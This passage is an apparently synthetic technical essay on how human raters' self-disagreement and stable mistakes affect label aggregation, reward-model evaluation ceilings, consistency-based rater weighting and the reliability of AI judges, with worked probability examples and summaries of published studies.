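The repeats revealed about three-quarters of the mistakes on real words and five-sixths of those on non-words. These fractions are approximate because the error rates come from the whole experiment and the changes only from the repeated block. Internal noise was typically about 0.6 times external noise. Burgess and Colborne found a ratio of 0.75 for a simple visual task, and the average was 1.35 in a later survey of perception experiments, many of them more complex. Diependaele and colleagues think the word task produced less noise mainly because it was easier, since the strings stayed on the screen until people answered.

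Participants also leaned slightly towards answering "non-word", so the researchers had to use a version of the equations that allows for bias. Such a bias itself causes repeated mistakes, because a person whose threshold is always too strict will keep rejecting the same borderline words.

Anyone with repeated labels and an answer key for some items can do the simple part of this analysis by subtracting d/2 from e. The full model is harder to justify for chatbot answers, because a misleading paragraph is not random noise with a known distribution.

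### Averaging one person's estimates

When the answer is a number, repeated judgements can do more than reveal inconsistency. Averaging them cancels some of the random error, and what remains is stable. If a person makes n independent estimates, the expected squared error of their average is

(squared bias) + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the person's estimates from one occasion to the next. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change.

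In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then had them guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from another person would have, and a second guess after three weeks helped about a third as much.

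These fractions give a rough estimate of how much of a person's individual error is stable. If S is the variance of the stable errors that differ between people, averaging two guesses by one person lowers the squared error by σ²/2, while averaging guesses by two people lowers it by (S + σ²)/2, because their stable errors partly cancel too. The ratio of the two gains is σ²/(S + σ²), so a ratio of one-third means that stable errors make up two-thirds of the variance. The immediate guesses imply nine-tenths, but people who had just answered probably stayed close to their first guess, which would make their errors look more stable than they are.

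*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) tested the idea on 1.2 million entries to three guessing competitions. Averaging one person's guesses again improved accuracy, especially when more time had passed between them. But averaging many guesses by one person was barely better than averaging two guesses by different people. In the same notation, S is then only slightly smaller than (S + σ²)/2, so S and σ² are about equal. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses by one person would therefore remove about half of the variance in their error. Neither kind of averaging would remove an error that everyone shares, such as a tendency to underestimate large quantities.

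### Stable mistakes about AI output

Raters who judge chatbot answers can make stable mistakes for several reasons, one of which is misreading the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else. This rater may repeat their scores almost perfectly, because they reflect a real preference about the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that consistency checks alone can't detect this problem. They suggest asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or testing whether particular items work differently for different groups of raters.

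If a rater repeats a mistake because the guidelines don't define "helpful", training that rater won't help the next person who reads them. Since raters can repeat the same mistake, we also can't assume that the more consistent PluriHarms raters were right to give higher harm scores.

Missing knowledge also causes repeated mistakes. Any Infinity-Chat annotators who missed the faulty definition of a linear graph because they didn't know the right one would probably miss it again a week later.

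Ignorance doesn't always produce stable mistakes, though. In the Dutch word experiment, self-agreement on the rarest words was close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who know they don't have the answer may guess, and a retest will catch many of their errors. The more serious problem is a rater who is confident and wrong, such as one who remembers an old population figure and marks the current one as an error every time.

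Raters may also use length or style as a shortcut. A response's length, headings and confident tone don't change between sessions, so a rater who relies on them will tend to make the same choice again, even if the two responses switch positions. Researchers can test for the shortcut by adding padding to one response and checking whether raters start to prefer it. A general preference for longer responses doesn't establish a mistake, since some longer responses are better.

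### When a statistical model trusts the wrong rater

Researchers often use statistical models to infer the right answers from several people's labels. Many of these models descend from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). In the paper's example, five anaesthetists graded each patient's fitness for an anaesthetic, and one of them did so three times.

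The model assumes that each patient has a true grade and that each observer's chance of giving any particular grade depends only on the patient's true grade. Nobody has to know the true grades in advance. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at them and uses it to estimate how often each observer is wrong. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

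The model also assumes that all the answers, including the three from the same person, are independent once we know the true grade. This is reasonable for random slips. But if the person has misunderstood something about a patient, the three answers contain the same mistake, and the model treats them as three separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose one rater reads a chatbot answer three times and marks it accurate each time, while two other raters each read it once and mark it inaccurate. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand. Each independent vote multiplies the odds in favor of its verdict by four (0.8/0.2). If all five votes were independent, the odds would be 4 to 1 that the answer is accurate, a probability of 80%. But if the first rater always repeats their first verdict, their three votes count as one, and the probability that the answer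 is accurate falls to 20%.

The problem gets worse when the model has to estimate the error rates too. Suppose one rater makes the same mistakes on 20% of items in all three readings, while three other raters read each item once and make random mistakes on 20%. With the correct error rate for the first rater, the model would predict that the rater's three answers differ on 48% of items, but they never do. The model can fit the data much better by setting that rater's error rate to zero. The other raters disagree with this rater on 32% of items, so the model then estimates their error rate as 32% instead of 20%.

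With enough of the other raters, the true answers fit the data better than the consistent rater's answers do. This takes about a dozen of them if the dataset is large and both the right answers and the mistakes are evenly split between the two options. Researchers can avoid giving the consistent rater extra weight by including only one reading per person, or by using a model in which one person's repeated answers can share a mistake. Neither change identifies the mistake. If only the consistent rater's answers are available, the model can fit them perfectly with an error rate of zero.

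### Evidence that exposes a stable mistake

A team needs information beyond a rater's own judgement to detect that rater's stable mistakes. It can look up a disputed date, ask raters to explain their answers, or add a second rater with different training, who will catch the mistakes the two don't share. It can also mix in items with known answers, including responses with planted errors.

Test items with known answers reveal a rater's repeated mistakes only if they cover the kinds of mistake the rater makes. If rater B from the opening example judged 15 items chosen at random from the same 100, B would have about a 3% chance of making no mistakes. But if the team wrote its own 15 test items and none contained an out-of-date figure, B would get every one right.

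## What self-disagreement means for models trained or tested on the labels

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicts which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. On 291 pairs in which participants had called one answer much better, it picked the same answer as the participant 72.8% of the time. In the retest, participants repeated 73.9% of such strong preferences. The paper describes the model as approaching that figure, but the model may still have much room to improve. A model can predict a rater's answers more accurately than the rater repeats them, so the real limit may be well above 73.9%.

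### The limit on predicting a label

Suppose a rater compares responses A and B on Monday and again on Thursday, and each time independently has an 80% chance of picking A. If we predict that Thursday's choice will match Monday's, we are right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for both A, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both B). If we always predict A, we are right 80% of the time. Predicting from Monday's choice is less accurate because the rater may have picked B by mistake that day.

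For any two-way question, let m be the chance that the rater gives their more usual answer, from 0.5 for a coin flip to 1 for certainty. The best prediction is always the usual answer, so no model can predict a single answer to the item with an accuracy above m. The limit for a whole dataset is the average of m, which we can call M. A retest measures something slightly different, the self-agreement rate a (or 1 − d), which is the average of m² + (1 − m)². Written in terms of M, this is

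a = M² + (1 − M)² + 2 × (variance of m)

For a given a, M is highest when the variance is zero, which means that every item is equally doubtful. Solving for M then gives (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. M is lowest when the rater is certain about some items and flips a coin for the rest. On both of those kinds of item m² + (1 − m)² equals m, so M equals a, while on any other item it is less than m. Therefore

a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

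The upper end is 1 minus the error rate from the two-option formula for independent repeats.

| Self-agreement | Limit if items are certain or coin flips | Limit if all items are equally doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 68% | 68% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

Models that predict average scores have a similar pair of benchmarks. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives one ceiling for a model that performs like a typical individual rater and another for an ideal model free of rater noise. Self-agreement resembles the first ceiling, so a model that matches it could still improve.

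### How close the memory study's model came

Participants agreed with themselves 73.9% of the time, which puts the limit on a model's accuracy between 73.9% and 84.6%. The limit is at the lower end if participants were certain about 48% of the pairs and chose at random in the other 52%, and at the upper end if they had the same 84.6% chance of choosing their usual favourite in every pair. The model's 72.8% is therefore between 1 and 12 percentage points below the limit.

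Many more repeats per pair could narrow this range. If participants judged each pair four times, all four answers would match on 54% of pairs in the first case and 51% in the second, a difference too small to detect without well over a thousand pairs. With ten answers per pair, the figures would be 48% and 19%.

The model was 88.8% accurate on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. If all pairs were equally doubtful, no model could expect more than 84.6% on any group of them, so some pairs were probably clearer than others and the limit is probably somewhat below the upper end. This evidence is weak, because that quarter is only about 73 of the 291 pairs and chance could easily explain a difference of four points.

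The range is also uncertain because there were only 46 repeats. The true self-agreement could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%, so the limit could be anywhere from 60% to 91%. Ties also affect the limit, because participants could switch to "about the same" while the model had only two options. If four of the 12 changes were moves to a tie, participants repeated 34 of the remaining 42 two-way choices (81.0%), and the limit is between 81.0% and 89.3%.

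The model also had to predict first answers that the researchers had selected for being strong, and these may have been steadier than the answers three days later. If the later answers matched a participant's usual preference 80% of the time, the first answers would have to match it about 90% of the time for the two sets to agree 73.9% of the time. The model's accuracy in predicting the first answers would then be limited to about 90%.

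Finally, the repeats came from ten people, while the 291 pairs came from a larger group. The limit describes how well a model could do with full knowledge of each person's tendencies on each pair. The model tested here had no data on the choices of the people it was tested on, and it used 12 features, such as which answer was longer or had more headings. It may not have had enough information to reach even 73.9%.

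The researchers left slight preferences out of the test because participants repeated only 58.6% of them. On these pairs the limit is between 58.6% and 70.8%, so even a perfect model would get a mediocre score. Leaving them out makes it easier to tell good models from bad ones, but the 72.8% figure doesn't cover the other 382 of the dataset's 673 preferences.

### Matching the labels and being right

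A model can predict a rater's labels well and still give wrong verdicts. In the earlier example, rater A slips at random and rater B always passes out-of-date figures, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The most accurate predictor of A's labels gives the right verdict every time, yet matches only 80% of the labels. A model can match all of B's labels, but only by passing every out-of-date figure, which makes it wrong 20% of the time.

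A model that is always right would match 80% of either rater's labels. If a developer tested models against B's labels, a model that had learned B's mistake would score 20 points higher than the model that is always right.

Suppose 80% of a set of binary labels are correct. A model that scores 80% when tested against them could be right anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time. It is right 100% of the time if it disagrees with the labels exactly where they are wrong, and 60% of the time if it copies all the wrong labels and disagrees only with correct ones.

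Knowing how many labels are wrong makes a high score easier to interpret. *TamilEOT* (2026) is a dataset for detecting when someone speaking Tamil on the telephone has finished their turn. The researchers estimate from one listener's check of 197 clips that 97.1% of the test labels are correct, so a model that matched many more than that would be matching some wrong labels. Their best model matched 86.13%, and wrong labels explain little of that shortfall. The listener also made errors. All seven labellers had contradicted three of the listener's verdicts, and the researchers sided with the labellers after hearing the clips again.

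### Taking a majority of repeated answers

One way to get steadier labels is to ask the same rater three times and keep the most common answer. If the rater is right with probability p each time and the answers are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

| One answer right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
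| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

Voting moves each item towards the rater's usual answer. When that answer is wrong, more votes make the label worse.

Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, where something in the responses tends to mislead them. Their single answers are right 70% of the time overall. Taking the majority of three answers from the same rater raises this to 76%, but no number of answers can raise it above 80%. Majority voting makes the labels more accurate, but it also makes them misleadingly consistent. Self-agreement rises from 66% for single answers to 78% for majorities of three, and the best possible model's match with the labels rises from 78% to 87%. That model gives the rater's usual answer to every item, so it is right 80% of the time whichever labels we use to test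 it.

### Giving consistent raters more weight

Another approach is to drop inconsistent raters or give their labels less weight. This makes sense for a rater who clicks at random, because their labels contain no information. Such a rater will repeat only about half of their choices between two options.

*How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that an annotator judges a share η of the samples carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The chance that two labels for the same sample match is then ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for inconsistency in careful work. If δ is zero, an annotator who repeats 75% of their labels was careful on half of the samples. Rater B, who carefully applies the wrong rule, would get a perfect score.

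Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, present software that weights training labels by the consistency of the annotators who gave them. It combines each annotator's self-agreement with their average agreement with the others, then scales the results so that the average weight is 1. Errors on a highly weighted annotator's labels add more to the model's training loss. Cook and colleagues report that this weighting raised one model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every category equally, from 0.691 to 0.740.

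The evidence comes from *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2024). Six students labelled whether social media posts repeated known false claims about the war in Ukraine, and each relabelled 120 posts two weeks later. The researchers trained two language models on either plain labels or "soft" labels that recorded how confident the annotators were.

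| Model and labels | Equal weights | Self-agreement only | Self-agreement and agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwHIN-BERT, plain | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.677 |
| TwHIN-BERT, soft | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.2, plain | 0.738 | 0.751 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.2, soft | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.756 |

Weighting by self-agreement alone improved results in three of the four cases, by 0.002 to 0.031. The combined weights did best with soft labels and worst with plain ones. The best weighted result's gain over the plain-label baseline was statistically significant for TwHIN-BERT (p = 0.008) but not for Llama (p = 0.675).

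Much of the model's improvement from 0.691 to 0.740 may be luck in training, because the weights ranged only from 0.96 to 1.04 and such adjustments seem too small to explain it. The weights were this close because the most self-consistent student agreed least with the others and the least self-consistent agreed most, so combining the two measures almost cancelled the differences. The test also used only posts that two students had confidently given the same label, so a mistake they both made would count as correct.

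The main objection to weighting by consistency is that it can give more weight to raters who consistently make the same mistakes. Suppose we measure self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, as the 2024 experiment did. If raters A and B use both verdicts about equally often, A scores 0.36 and B scores 1, so B's labels count almost three times as much, although B is no more accurate. B's mistakes are also more harmful for training because they follow a rule that the model can learn, while a model with enough examples can learn to ignore A's random slips.

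Weighting can also remove real uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. Many reward models convert the odds of a preference into a difference between two scores, so a 60–40 split implies a gap of 0.4 and a 90–10 split a gap of 2.2. If a team drops the raters who waver, or the pairs they waver on, the model trains on mostly one-sided choices and may learn to give very different scores to responses of similar quality.

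The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. This reduces the effect of ambiguous pairs, but also of pairs on which people consistently have different preferences. The method leaves out tie votes when calculating disagreement, so that indifference doesn't count as disagreement.

Developers can use such weights in testing as well as training. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which actions they would like a robot to take in 1,800 scenes, and scored models on how well they predicted each person's choices. The overall score gives more weight to people who were more consistent on 20 repeated scenes. This reduces the effect of careless answers, but it also means that failures to predict people with unsettled preferences count for less. Reporting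 an unweighted score as well would show how much the weighting changes the results.

Twenty repeats are also too few to rank people. If an annotator's true self-agreement on a two-way choice is 74%, the margin of error is about 19 points either way. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but their own costing allows for more. If five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and provides 100 repeats per person. That reduces the margin to about 9 points, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to tell two careful raters apart.

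Dropping raters who do little better than chance is therefore easy to justify. Weighting raters more finely needs evidence from items with known answers. Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect of filtering or weighting on reward models an open question. They found that filtering changed many majority verdicts on harm, but this doesn't settle the question because nobody knows which verdicts were right.

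### Running an AI judge again

Developers often use AI models as judges in place of people, and rerunning a model is cheap. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models three times each on the same material. When judging pairs of chatbot conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of them. So d, the rate at which two runs disagree, was at least 25.8%. If each comparison has one right verdict, at least 12.9% of the judgements were wrong.

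Turning off random sampling reduces a model judge's d to zero, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. When Qwen 3 checked whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, its accuracy was 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% with it. Taking the majority of three sampled runs gave 80.6%.

Newer judges also make stable mistakes. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models read records of AI agents using computers and decide whether each agent had completed its task. Rerunning the same judge changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, which implies a minimum error rate of 3% to 4.5%, but even the most accurate judge was wrong 10.3% of the time. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common mistake for every judge and made up two-thirds of all errors. Because the best judges failed on the same difficult cases, a majority vote among three of them was only about one percentage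 point more accurate than the best one alone.

The memory study found a similar problem with GPT-5.2 as a judge. The model chose the same response in both presentation orders for 77.7% of pairs, but matched the participant's choice on only 60.2% of those pairs. Across all pairs, it favoured answers that used stored facts in 67.2% of cases, compared with 45.0% for participants.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ask researchers to collect repeated human judgements, which the benchmarks they used lack. They suggest that human self-agreement would be an upper limit on the consistency we should expect from AI judges. This can't be a strict limit, because a judge without sampling can repeat every verdict. Human self-agreement does limit how well a judge can match human labels. If an AI judge matches 72% of people's two-way choices and those people repeat 74% of them, the judge may be close to the best possible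 match. If they repeat 90%, the judge is at least 18 points below it.

A fair comparison of consistency requires people and models to judge the same items in the same format. The people also need a long enough gap between rounds to forget their earlier answers, since an AI judge normally starts each run with no record of the last one.
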